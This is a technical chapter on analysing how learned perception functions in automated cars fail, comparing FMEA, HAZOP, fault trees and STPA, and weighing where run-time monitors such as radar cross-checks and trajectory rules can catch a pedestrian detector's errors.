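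The following table gives some of the assumptions behind the examples and ways in which a car might check them.

| Assumption | Possible check during driving |
|---|---|
| The image is bright and clear enough | Reject images by brightness, noise or damage |
| Fog is no thicker than in the tests | Estimate the visibility distance |
| The car can stop within 80 metres | Compare speed with available braking |
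| The brakes can deliver 8 m/s² | Estimate road friction |
| Missed frames are independent | None for a single journey |

Even a perfect monitor of the assumptions will not detect errors that occur while every assumption holds. A network that meets the 95% requirement may still miss the sign in 5% of frames on a clear day, and only a monitor that checks the network's output or its effects can catch those misses.

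The last row of the table requires data from many journeys. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes *safety performance indicators*, measurements that developers attach to the claims of a safety case to check whether the underlying assumptions hold. One such indicator could record how many consecutive frames the detector misses an object that it finds later. If long runs of misses are more common than independence predicts, the developers have to recalculate the bound. This record would omit objects that the detector never finds, so the developers would also need a second source, such as radar or manually labelled recordings.

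## Analysing how the learned function fails

A limit such as 19 missed frames in 150 specifies how many errors the car can tolerate, but not why the detector misses people or whether another part of the car could detect the error in time. Engineers usually examine such questions with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a table with at least one row for each way a component can fail. The US military developed the method in 1949 and Ford later adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018).

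### The columns, and how they change

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes how a conventional FMEA is done. Analysts divide the system into components and write down what each one is for. For every component, they list the failure modes, with the cause and effect of each. They then rate how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how well existing controls detect its cause. They multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*, which the team uses to decide what to tackle first.

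The analysis works upwards, because the effect of a failure in one component becomes a failure mode at the next level. At the lower level, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) identifies 26 kinds of failure in the five parts of a vehicle camera, from dead pixels to condensation and lens flare. These have only two effects at the camera's output: no image or an altered image. A simple timer can detect a missing image, but an altered image goes on to the detector, which may miss a pedestrian, and the car may not brake.

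A learned function can fail while every part works, so the usual "cause" column is not enough. The adapted table has six columns:

- **Output failure mode:** for example, a missed person.
- **Insufficiency:** for example, poor performance on people against the light.
- **Triggering condition:** for example, low sun.
- **Effect on the vehicle:** what the car then does in a particular scenario.
- **Design-time measure:** what developers do before release to make the error rarer.
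- **Operation-time measure:** what the car does on the road to detect the error or limit its effect.

Filling in the fourth column takes the most work. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* notes that it is difficult to find a complete or even representative set of scenes for examining the effects. The scenarios used to set the acceptance criterion are a good place to start, since the team has already estimated how often they occur.

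Burton published part of such an analysis for a pedestrian detector. In simplified form, without the causes and metrics, it looks like this:

| Error class | Insufficiency | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Balanced training set | None |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence scores | Temperature scaling | None |
| Missed person | Sensitivity to small input changes | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
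| Missed person | Poor generalisation | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False person | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Checks on the output |
| False person | Poor generalisation after a shift in the data | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Temperature scaling rescales the confidence scores to match the network's real success rate. Adversarial training adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data. A robustness certificate is a proof that no disturbance below a certain size can change the output for a given image.

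Burton's table has no columns for triggering conditions or effects on the vehicle, although triggering conditions are part of the causal model behind it. The published part also has no rows for errors in position or timing, even though the acceptance criterion in the same example requires the network to detect pedestrians often and accurately enough within any sequence of N images. Anyone using the table as a template would need to add these columns and rows.

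### Six rows for the pedestrian detector

The rows below extend Burton's analysis to the car that brakes for pedestrians. The entries are illustrative, and a real analysis would have several rows for each failure mode.

| Failure mode | Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Effect on the vehicle | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in every image | Poor generalisation | Dark coat against low sun | Does not brake | More such training images; tests by lighting and clothing | Comparison with radar |
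| Detected late | Weak on small or partly hidden people | Child emerging between parked cars | Brakes too late | Tests by distance and degree of occlusion | Lower speed where the view is short |
| Intermittent | Sensitivity to small input changes | Moving shadows | Interrupts braking | Adversarial training; better choice of threshold | Tracker bridges gaps; count of lost detections |
| Misplaced | Distance inferred from apparent height | Child taken for a distant adult | Brakes too late | Training with measured distances | Comparison with radar distance; check of implied speed |
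| Misclassified | Unreliable confidence scores | Person pushing a bicycle | Predicts the wrong movement | Temperature scaling; more examples | Cautious reaction to any unprotected road user |
| False | Spurious correlations | Life-size figure on a poster | Brakes hard for nothing | More images of posters without a braking target | Check of size, distance and movement |

For each row, the team must then establish whether the car can observe the error at run time, by what means, and soon enough. If it can, a monitor may take over part of the requirement. Otherwise, the requirement stays with the network, or the team has to restrict where and how fast the car drives.

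How soon a monitor must react depends on the scenario. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, 1.3 seconds remain before full braking has to begin. At 20 metres, only 0.6 seconds remain. Suppose a monitor needs five images at ten a second to confirm a discrepancy, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. The total of 0.7 seconds is short enough at 30 metres but too long at 20. The analyst should therefore split the missed-person row, because the monitor covers only the 30-metre case.

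| Failure mode | What could reveal the error | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in every image | An independent sensor | Only if the person is far enough away |
| Detected late | The first detection, at a suspiciously short distance | No, not for this person |
| Intermittent | The detector's own recent output | Usually, within a few images |
| Misplaced | Radar distance or an implausible speed | Usually, if the error is large |
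| Misclassified | A class that changes from image to image | Not if the wrong class is stable |
| False | Radar, size or movement at the reported place | Yes, at the cost of some delay |

Late detection is the failure least suitable for a monitor. When the detector first reports a person at 10 metres, the report implies that the detector missed the person earlier, but the car can no longer stop. Developers can still use the record to count such cases across a fleet. If the output is late because the computer was slow, a timer can catch the delay, so the two causes of lateness belong in separate rows.

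A large position error can be detectable through the apparent speed it produces. Suppose the software estimates distance from apparent height and assumes that everyone is 1.7 metres tall. It will place a 1.1-metre child who is 20 metres away at about 31 metres. As the car approaches at 50 km/h, the estimated distance shrinks too fast, as if the child were running towards the car at 27 km/h. A check on speed could flag this error, but not a constant offset in distance, which leaves the apparent speed unchanged.

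False detections are easier to check than misses because the monitor has a specific detection to examine. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests a simple filter: if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the software can reject anything taller. Such a rule can't be applied to a person the network has failed to detect. Burton therefore warns that there may be no effective measure against misses during operation, while filters may catch a high share of false detections. Developers can then tune the network to miss fewer people, accept that it will produce more false alarms, and use the filter to remove those.

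That trade-off makes the filter itself a safety concern. It can discard the detection of a real pedestrian, and each check adds delay. Waiting for three more images adds 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. The filter needs its own row in the FMEA, with "rejects a real person" as a failure mode.

Misclassification matters only if the car reacts differently to different classes. If it brakes equally for pedestrians and cyclists, confusing them may do little harm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that the simplest response, braking for every object, is too conservative. A laser scanner detects an object but may not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly could be enough.

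### Whether learning adds new failure modes

Hand-written software could produce all six of these failure modes. Salay and colleagues (2017) go further, concluding that the failure analysis is no different for a learned function and that ISO 26262's existing recommendations apply. They accept that learning brings its own faults, such as a poor training set, network structure or learning algorithm. But they argue that such a fault can only raise the error rate, and that the result is always an incorrect output for some input, which is also the form most software failures take.

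This is right about the first column of the table but is little help to an analyst with the others. "Incorrect output" covers both missing a pedestrian in one image and missing one for three seconds, and only the second is likely to kill. Two of the same authors helped to make this distinction in the 2021 paper that calculated a crash probability for stopped cars, where Salay and colleagues define a *hazardous misperception pattern* as a driving scenario together with the sequences of errors that cause harm in it.

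A car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic may turn too early because its detector misses an approaching car over several frames or misjudges that car's position or speed. The same error may be harmless if the other car is far away. A useful FMEA row therefore states how long the error lasts, at what distance it occurs and in which scenario. Conventional software may need this detail too, but a learned function always has some error rate, so its developers cannot fix every error and leave the duration out.

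Shared triggering conditions also change the analysis. The 2017 paper recommends redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them reveals an error. This works only if they fail at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that low sun affects 1% of approaches, and that each recogniser then misses the pedestrian half the time. In all other conditions, each misses 0.5%. Each would miss about 1% overall, so if their failures were independent, both would miss the same person in about 1 approach in 10,000. But because low sun affects both, they would both miss in about 25 in 10,000. They would also agree in those cases, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

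Engineers who look for common causes of failure in conventional systems check for shared power supplies, processors or code. Two recognisers that share none of these can still fail together because of the weather. An FMEA that lists triggering conditions shows these common causes. If the same condition appears in both the detector's and the monitor's rows, the team cannot multiply their failure rates to calculate how often both fail together.

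### Kinds of run-time threat

A monitor's possible responses depend on the triggering condition. Ferreira and colleagues sort the inputs that cause dangerous predictions into several kinds of "threats".

The network is sometimes wrong even when an image resembles its training data. A monitor that checks only for unusual images will not catch these errors.

Novelty means that the input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained to recognise. If a dog crosses the road and the training data had no class for dogs, every class the network can choose is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the reaction to novelty should not rely on a better estimate of the right answer. The braking car should therefore react safely without knowing what the object is.

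Under distribution shift, the data on the road differ from the training data, although the classes are the same. Some shifts, such as fog, snow and sensor noise, change the image quality, and noise reduction or a backup sensor may help. Others change the objects themselves, for instance when a detector trained in summer has to detect people in winter clothes or a truck lying on its side. Ferreira and colleagues say that neither measure can deal with this second kind. That is convincing for a second camera that feeds the same network, but less so for radar, since the colour of a coat does not affect the echo.

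An attacker can alter the input, for example by painting lines on the road that the network mistakes for lane markings. Such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too, so Ferreira and colleagues call for monitors designed to detect attacks.

Much research on monitoring concentrates on detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a learned function can handle many of these correctly and still fail on familiar ones. Suppose a test contains 10,000 images, of which 500 are unfamiliar, and the learned function makes 50 errors on those and 95 on the rest. A monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar images would flag all 500, but would catch only 50 of the 145 errors, about a third, and raise 450 needless alarms. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, while still testing them against every relevant threat.

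In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2023) identifies categories of error in a pedestrian detector and first tries to remedy them with more suitable training data. The thesis adds anomaly detection during driving for inputs that differ strongly from the training and test data. One anomaly detector, FACER, learns to recognise types of noise, and the other, ReverseVAE, detects inputs outside the training distribution. Neither targets errors on ordinary images, so those errors need a separate row and a different measure.

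### Rating confusions by what the car does

A classifier's accuracy treats all confusions alike. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed a classification FMEA in 2019 that instead rates each confusion by the control action it causes. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. For the pedestrian brake, part of such an analysis might look like this:

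| True object | Reported as | Control action | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Brakes, but predicts a faster movement | Medium |
| Pedestrian | Road surface | Does not brake | High |
| Cyclist | Pedestrian | Brakes, but predicts a slower movement | Medium |
| Plastic bag | Pedestrian | Brakes hard | Depends on traffic behind |

This reveals dangerous confusions that an average score hides. A network can become more accurate by separating cyclists from pedestrians more often, while confusing pedestrians with the road as often as before. A team can use the ratings to decide which confusions need more training data and which a monitor must catch. But a table of class confusions does not readily cover a person whom the network classifies correctly but puts in the wrong place or detects a second too late. The table adds detail to the misclassification row but does not replace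 the other rows.

### Following the development pipeline

Analysing outputs can show that the detector misses people in winter coats, but not what in the development process allowed this. To find such causes, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, adapt the process FMEA that manufacturers use for production lines to eleven development steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. Their template lists possible failures at each step, with causes and established countermeasures. Teams use guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to identify further failures.

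For example, if a team takes too long to request or collect data, it may train the model on data from the wrong season. Specifying the season, place, time of day or weather in the request can counter this. At the validation step, a test set derived from other project data can make the model seem more reliable than it is, so the template requires an independent one. An FMEA of the detector's outputs would probably reveal neither problem until it had affected the test results.

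Some of the template's countermeasures are weak. It recommends documenting data transformations to counter inadequate selection or construction of input features, but documentation helps people find the mistake later and does not prevent it. It also recommends optimising the model's settings to counter an incorrect choice of algorithm, but this leaves the unsuitable algorithm in place. A team can use the template as a checklist, but it should confirm that each measure addresses the cause listed in its row.

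The 2025 paper also does not demonstrate a benefit in a project, and leaves this to future work. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), reports applications to automated vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero", which defines the problem and analyses hazards at system level, and a step for constructing the labels or rewards from which the model learns. It also introduces rating criteria specific to machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. Step Zero closes the most serious gap for dividing requirements, because without it a team can rank faults in the pipeline but cannot say which of the resulting errors endanger anyone.

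Other industries are also starting to analyse how learned functions fail. For example, the machine-learning handbook of the European space standards body, ECSS (2024), contains a taxonomy of failure modes and an example FMEA table.

### Guide words, trees and control loops

An FMEA contains only the failure modes that somebody thought of. A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) makes omissions less likely by applying a fixed set of guide words to each intended output. For the detector's list of pedestrians, "no" gives a missed person, "late" a late detection and "other than" a wrong class. The guide words also suggest errors that the six rows leave out. "Less" could mean that the detector reports three people in a group of five. "As well as" could mean that it reports one person twice, and "reverse" that it reports someone walking towards the road as walking away. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like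 Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends the approach to several levels of a system with learned components.

HAZOP and FMEA mostly consider one deviation at a time. Sulaman and colleagues describe the restriction to single causes as a general limitation of FMEA and suggest combining FMEA with fault trees. A fault tree for the event "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" joins "detector misses the pedestrian" and "monitor does not signal" with an AND gate, because both must happen. If low sun appears as a cause in both branches, the monitor gives less protection than if the two failures were independent.

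A classical fault tree covers faults, but the analysis of a learned function must also include insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Zeller's *component fault and deficiency tree* combines them, so a broken windscreen heater and natural fog can appear in the same analysis of a blurred image. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) refers to this work and uses networks of conditional probabilities. Such a network can show that low sun makes a miss more likely, whereas an ordinary gate shows only which combinations of events lead to the result, but analysts have to estimate all the probabilities in the network.

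Some accidents happen although no component fails in the sense of an FMEA. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) looks for these by treating safety as a control problem. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe its steps: define the accidents and hazards, draw the control loops, identify unsafe control actions, find scenarios that could cause them and derive safety requirements. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the brakes:

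- The car does not brake although it should.
- It brakes when braking is dangerous.
- It brakes too early, too late or in the wrong order relative to other actions.
- It stops braking too soon or continues too long.

A monitor might slow the car because radar has found a pedestrian that the detector did not report. If the echo then fades briefly, the monitor withdraws its signal, and the planner, which has no pedestrian on its list, accelerates again. The monitor and the planner both behave as specified, but together they stop braking too soon. A row-by-row analysis of the detector would not reveal this hazard, which matters when dividing the safety requirements because adding the monitor created it.

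Ordinary STPA also has gaps when applied to learned functions. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers and found that most model only the system in operation. According to their table, just two also include the development process. All the studies treat a component as the smallest unit. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training and the other stages of development, and also covers the network's individual layers. They demonstrate it on an emergency brake controlled by a learned agent. The development loops can reveal causes that are not visible in operation. The layer analysis is harder to rely on because engineers often cannot tell what a particular layer contributes to an error.

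There is little evidence that one of these methods finds more hazards than another in practice. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system and found similar results, but they assumed a simple object detection system, so the comparison is weak evidence about learned functions. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) compared methods on an automatic emergency brake and discussed combining them. However, it used a framework for judging how readily people accept a technology, which does not measure how many hazards a method finds. An FMEA of the outputs is the natural basis for dividing requirements, since its rows correspond to errors that a monitor might catch. A fault tree can then test whether the monitor fails together with the function, and STPA can test whether the two interfere with each other.

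### Why the ratings mislead

Ratings are the weakest part of an FMEA for a learned function, and occurrence is the hardest to rate. A medical-device guide in the trade magazine Quality Digest bases occurrence on validation data, so a model that is 94% accurate has a failure rate of about 6%. For a vehicle, that rate depends on which images the testers chose. Like the 95% requirement for stop signs, it also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or persistent. Field data can correct for the choice of images, but only in conditions that occur often enough to measure.

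Even the rating scales can be unsuitable. The lowest occurrence rating on the five-point scale of Sulaman and colleagues corresponds to 0.01%. A detector that processes ten images a second would make 3.6 errors an hour if it erred in 0.01% of images. Whether that is "very low" depends on how long each error lasts and whether anyone is in the way, and the rating accounts for neither.

Ceccarelli and Secci could not assign credible risk ratings to their camera failures because they had no reference data. Instead, they altered road images to reproduce the failures, ran six object detectors on the altered images and measured how far performance fell. They also injected failures into a simulated self-driving car. Any team with a trained detector can measure the effects of failures this way instead of guessing them. The method does not show how often lenses crack or cameras ice up, so filling in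 the occurrence column requires data from vehicles.

Multiplying the ratings can also rank a minor problem above a dangerous one. For example, on five-point scales where 5 is worst, a missed pedestrian might have severity 5, occurrence 2 and detection 2, which gives 20, while a minor comfort problem with ratings of 2, 4 and 3 scores 24. The ratings are only ranks, so they don't justify treating an occurrence of 4 as exactly twice as bad as 2.

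The detection scale can also run in the wrong direction. Sulaman and colleagues give 5 to causes that existing controls detect best, then multiply this by severity and occurrence. A catastrophic failure with medium occurrence therefore scores 15 if its cause is almost undetectable and 75 if it is almost certain to be detected. A team that used this scale to set priorities would start with the failures it could already detect best. The error does not affect their qualitative comparison of the two methods, but anyone reusing the scale should reverse it.

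The top detection band runs from 80% to 100%, so a monitor that misses one hazardous error in five gets the same rating as one that misses one in 10,000. The team needs to know about this 2,000-fold difference, so the table should state diagnostic coverage as a number, with its uncertainty.

Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, reports that the car industry's joint handbook dropped the risk priority number in 2019 because of its mathematical problems. The handbook replaced it with *action priority*, which is read from a table for each combination of ratings. This avoids multiplying the ratings, but the priority still depends on an occurrence rating that may be a guess.

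In an ordinary design FMEA, detection means finding a problem before release, for instance in a test, whereas a monitor detects an error in a car on the road. A supplement called FMEA-MSR, for "monitoring and system response", covers detection on the road and suits the division between function and monitor better. It is one of 15 methods in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA whose scope includes AI models. VDA states that even the latest FMEA has methodological limitations for software risks, and recommends choosing methods by development phase.

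### Triggering conditions that nobody has listed

Adjusting the ratings in an FMEA cannot make up for a missing row. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe how ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. An FMEA can handle the known hazardous scenarios. The unknown hazardous ones have no known triggering condition to enter in the table, so a completed form can make the analysis look more complete than it is.

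Teams can shorten the list of unknowns by working backwards from errors. Burton recommends tracing individual validation failures to their causes, alongside the forward analysis in the table. If the detector misses a person carrying a large umbrella, testers can search for similar images, measure the miss rate and add a row to the table. Adee and colleagues have worked on more systematic ways to discover the conditions that limit perception. Unexplained failures should stay in the table, marked "trigger unknown", because deleting them would hide a risk the team has already observed.

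The unknown rows also affect the choice of monitor. Unlike a brightness check, a comparison with radar can catch a missed pedestrian even if nobody knows why the network failed, as long as the cause does not also weaken the radar echo.

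## Choosing where a monitor observes the system

The pedestrian detector's network and post-processing turn the camera image into a list of people. The planner turns the list into a trajectory, and the brakes and steering turn the trajectory into motion. A monitor can observe any of these stages or compare one of them with a second sensor, such as radar. Its position affects which failure modes it can reveal, how early it can react and how much it has in common with the function it checks.

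Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal mechanisms, in which the model itself estimates whether its answer is reliable, from external ones, which work separately from the model. They sort the external ones according to whether they observe the input, the hidden layers, the output or another sensor. Conventional safety monitors come later in the signal path and check the system's decisions.

### The camera image

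The earliest place to monitor is the input image, before the network processes it. Conventional image processing can measure brightness, noise and sharpness and compare them with normal values. According to Ferreira and colleagues, this works well for sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and researchers have used it to find water drops in images. It does not help detect an unfamiliar object or unusual clothing in an otherwise clean image.

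An *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, has a better chance with these because it tends to reconstruct images badly when they differ from its training data. But two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the autoencoder may reconstruct an image well even though the detector fails on it.

An image check uses little of the available time. With a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h has 1.3 seconds before it must brake fully, and the check doesn't have to wait for the network. The check uses the same camera as the detector but not its network, so another team can develop it, but it also gives no information about how the network will handle the image. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such checks are effective if the operational design domain is clearly defined and the model is reliably free of errors within it. A pedestrian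 detector does not meet the second condition, because it can miss someone in a bright, sharp image.

### Activations and confidence

*Activations* are the values that a network's hidden layers compute. A monitor can store the activation patterns that training images produce and flag any image that produces a different one. FACER, one of the anomaly detectors in Gauerhof's thesis, combines activations from several layers. Such a monitor can react to an image that looks ordinary but produces unusual activations in this particular network. There are no settled guidelines on which layers to observe, and Ferreira and colleagues report that the best choice varies between datasets.

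Activation monitors share more with the detector than any other external monitor does. They use the same image, the same trained weights and often the same processor. If the network mistakes a person in a grey coat for part of the road surface, the activations may resemble those for an empty road, in which case the monitor would not flag the error. Activation monitors also require the network's supplier to provide access to the hidden layers, and developers must refit the monitor after every retraining.

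Internal mechanisms build the check into the model. With *Monte Carlo dropout*, for example, the network processes the same image several times with different randomly chosen neurons switched off. Large differences between the results indicate uncertainty. If one pass takes 30 milliseconds, ten passes in sequence take 0.3 seconds. Ferreira and colleagues find that the available approximations are either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

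Reading the confidence score takes almost no computation, but networks often give wrong answers high scores. Methods that correct the scores have shown promise with unfamiliar inputs, but seem to do worse at detecting the model's errors. A missed pedestrian also has no score in the final list. A monitor could read the weak candidates before post-processing discards them, and check those in the car's path against radar. This would recover people for whom the network produced only a weak candidate, but not those for whom it produced none.

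### The output over time

A check on successive outputs needs no access to the network. Ferreira and colleagues cite a monitor by Kang and colleagues that flags flickering, where an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. Such a check can reject a false pedestrian that a reflection produces for only two frames, and it can report the gap when a real pedestrian goes undetected for two frames. It can also flag a speed or size that no person could have.

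All these tests require at least one detection. If the network never reports the pedestrian, its output is a consistent sequence of empty lists, so it passes. Finding the missed pedestrian requires another sensor or algorithm.

The same limitation affects monitors that combine several checks. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system by Borg and colleagues that uses machine learning. Its "safety cage" combines a learned anomaly detector with rules that check, for example, whether the situation is physically possible. The anomaly detector examines only images in which the system has already detected a possible pedestrian, so it guards against needless braking but not against failures to detect a pedestrian.

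Another algorithm can be a second network that processes the same images, but low sun can cause both to fail, as with the redundant recognisers. Checks over time also take up part of the 1.3 seconds because they need several images.

### A second sensor

A monitor with its own sensor can reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. It matches the objects from both sources by position and reports any left unmatched. In one example from Ferreira and colleagues, the monitor uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to check whether a network has divided an image into plausible surfaces. In their other example, it runs an object detector on images from a second camera and treats disagreement as a sign of a missed object.

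A second camera gives less protection than it appears to if both cameras feed the same network. Comparing the two results will reveal an unstable detection that depends on the exact viewpoint, but the network may miss a person in a dark coat in both images. Radar or lidar with separate processing shares much less with the detector. The two still have in common the weather, the calibration that aligns the sensors, and the developers' assumptions about what can appear on a road.

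These geometric comparisons can reveal missed objects, phantom objects and wrong positions, but a simple distance sensor cannot show that the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. Other sources are even more specialised. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists plausibility checks against maps, satellite positioning and odometry (measured travel). A map can show that the network has missed a stop sign, but not that it has missed a pedestrian.

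A monitor that compares two sensors can also miss faults because of how it compares them. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a test for missed or phantom obstacles that compares how many obstacles each sensor reports in the area both cover. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a phantom elsewhere, the counts still agree. The paper's position test would probably catch the error, because it pairs the closest obstacles and requires them to be less than 2.5 metres apart, but it would report the wrong failure mode. That threshold is also too coarse for automatic pedestrian braking, since it doesn't distinguish a person on the kerb from one in front of the car.

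### The trajectory and the vehicle's motion

Further along, a monitor can check the planned trajectory against rules. The best-known rules are Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a check passes on only commands that keep the car within a safety envelope. The check can therefore stop a dangerous plan without identifying what went wrong in the planner.

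For a car that follows another, RSS sets this minimum distance:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

The following car travels at speed v. In the worst case, it accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only b. The vehicle ahead travels at speed u and brakes at no more than c. For a stationary obstacle, u is zero, so the last term is also zero.

If ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b is 6 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 26 metres between itself and a stationary obstacle. In the earlier example, the software estimated that a child was 31 metres away when the real distance was 20 metres. A check that uses this estimate approves the trajectory, although the car is almost 6 metres too close. If the detector misses the child, the check has no distance to test. Ferreira and colleagues make the general point that traditional monitors are often built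 on the assumption that perception is reliable.

One way around this is to require evidence that the path is clear. In Certified Control, designed by Jackson and colleagues and described by Aniculaesei and colleagues, the main controller must attach to each proposed action a certificate containing evidence that the action is safe. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence is inadequate. The published illustration uses lidar data. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, an ordinary trajectory check passes because the object list is empty, but a certificate should fail if lidar points from the pedestrian lie in the path.

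The last observation point is the vehicle's motion. A monitor that compares commanded with actual deceleration can detect weak brakes but not a missed pedestrian, because the car still moves as commanded. To detect that error, the monitor needs its own information about the surroundings. The cage that Aniculaesei and colleagues built for automated parcel delivery uses the current speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone along the braking path, then uses lidar to check the zone for obstacles. A second check rejects camera images that are not sharp enough.

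This monitor relies on neither the pedestrian detector nor the planned trajectory, but its safety requirement covers only static obstacles. Suppose the zone extends one metre beyond each side of the car. A person walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s enters it only 0.7 seconds before stepping into the car's path. At 50 km/h the car covers about 9 metres in that time, but it needs 12 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². A wider zone would give more warning, but the car would also brake for people who stay on the pavement.

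Monitors near the actuators detect errors late mainly because an error must first affect the car, and their computing time matters much less. If the system misses a pedestrian 30 metres away, the car's motion is unaffected until the car should have started braking, and by then most of the 1.3 seconds may have passed.

### Failure modes against observation points

The matrix below plots the pedestrian detector's six failure modes against the observation points. The last two columns assume monitors without their own sensors. The entries are engineering judgements, which a team should replace with measurements for its own system.

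| Failure mode | Image | Activations | Output over time | Second sensor | Trajectory | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in every image | If the image is poor | If the pattern is unusual | No | Yes | No | No |
| Detected late | If the image is poor | If the pattern is unusual | Only afterwards | If it has a clear view earlier | Only afterwards | Only afterwards |
| Intermittent | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | If the plan changes abruptly | When braking stops |
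| Misplaced | Rarely | Rarely | If speed or size is implausible | Yes | No | No |
| Misclassified | Rarely | Sometimes | If the class changes | Rarely | No | No |
| False | Rarely | Sometimes | If brief or implausible | Yes | No | Only as hard braking |

The top row matters most to the design because a persistent miss is the most dangerous error, and only the second sensor reveals it when the image is good. The radar comparison therefore comes first, and the other monitors cover the errors it misses.

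| Monitor | What it covers | What it shares with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with radar | Persistent misses, wrong positions, phantoms | Weather, calibration, assumptions about the road |
| Output over time | Phantoms, gaps, implausible speeds | Camera, network and tracker |
| Brightness and sharpness | Conditions in which misses are likely | Camera |
| Trajectory check with radar objects added | Plans that pass too close to any known object | Detector's list, but not as the only source |
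| Commanded against actual braking | Brakes that do not deliver | Nothing |

The modified trajectory check uses the radar's objects as well as the detector's, so an empty list from the camera cannot make a dangerous plan look safe. But the check now depends on the radar, so a radar failure disables two monitors at once.

None of these monitors can catch a stable misclassification or give enough warning of a child who emerges from between parked cars. The network itself must meet the safety requirements for these cases, or the car must drive more slowly where it cannot see far ahead.

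### Finding out which module failed

A disagreement between radar and camera doesn't show which is wrong. The camera may have missed a pedestrian, or the radar may have picked up a reflection from a metal cover in the road. *Diagnosability* is the largest number of simultaneous failures that a set of tests can always trace to the right modules. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, take the idea from research on multiprocessor computers that dates from the 1960s.

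In a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, a test can compare the outputs of each pair of sensors. The test passes if both outputs are right and fails if exactly one is wrong. It may also pass if both are wrong in the same way.

| What fails | Camera–radar | Camera–lidar | Radar–lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Radar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
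| Lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar miss the same person | Fail | Pass | Fail |

If at most one sensor can fail, the results identify it. The first two tests are enough, because each of the four cases gives a different pair of results. With only two sensors and one test, a car can detect a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong.

The last row is the dangerous case because it matches the row for a radar failure. A system that assumes single failures would treat the radar's report as a false detection and ignore the only sensor that has detected the pedestrian. A majority vote would produce the same error.

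To identify up to t failures, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, and at least t other modules must test each one. The tests also must not be concentrated in too small a part of the system. Identifying two failures therefore requires at least five modules and ten tests.

Antonante and colleagues illustrate the limit with five modules in a ring, in which each module tests the next:

1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1

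A working module tests its neighbour correctly, but a faulty module's result is unreliable. Suppose module 1 is faulty. Module 5's test of module 1 then fails, while the tests by modules 2, 3 and 4 pass. If only one module can be faulty, the failed test means that it is either module 1 or module 5. Module 4's test of module 5 passed, so the faulty module must be module 1.

Suppose two modules can be faulty. Only module 1 tests module 2, so if module 1 is faulty, nobody can tell whether module 2 works. A fault in module 1 alone can produce the same results as faults in both modules. If each module tests the next two modules in the ring, the ten tests can identify any two faulty modules.

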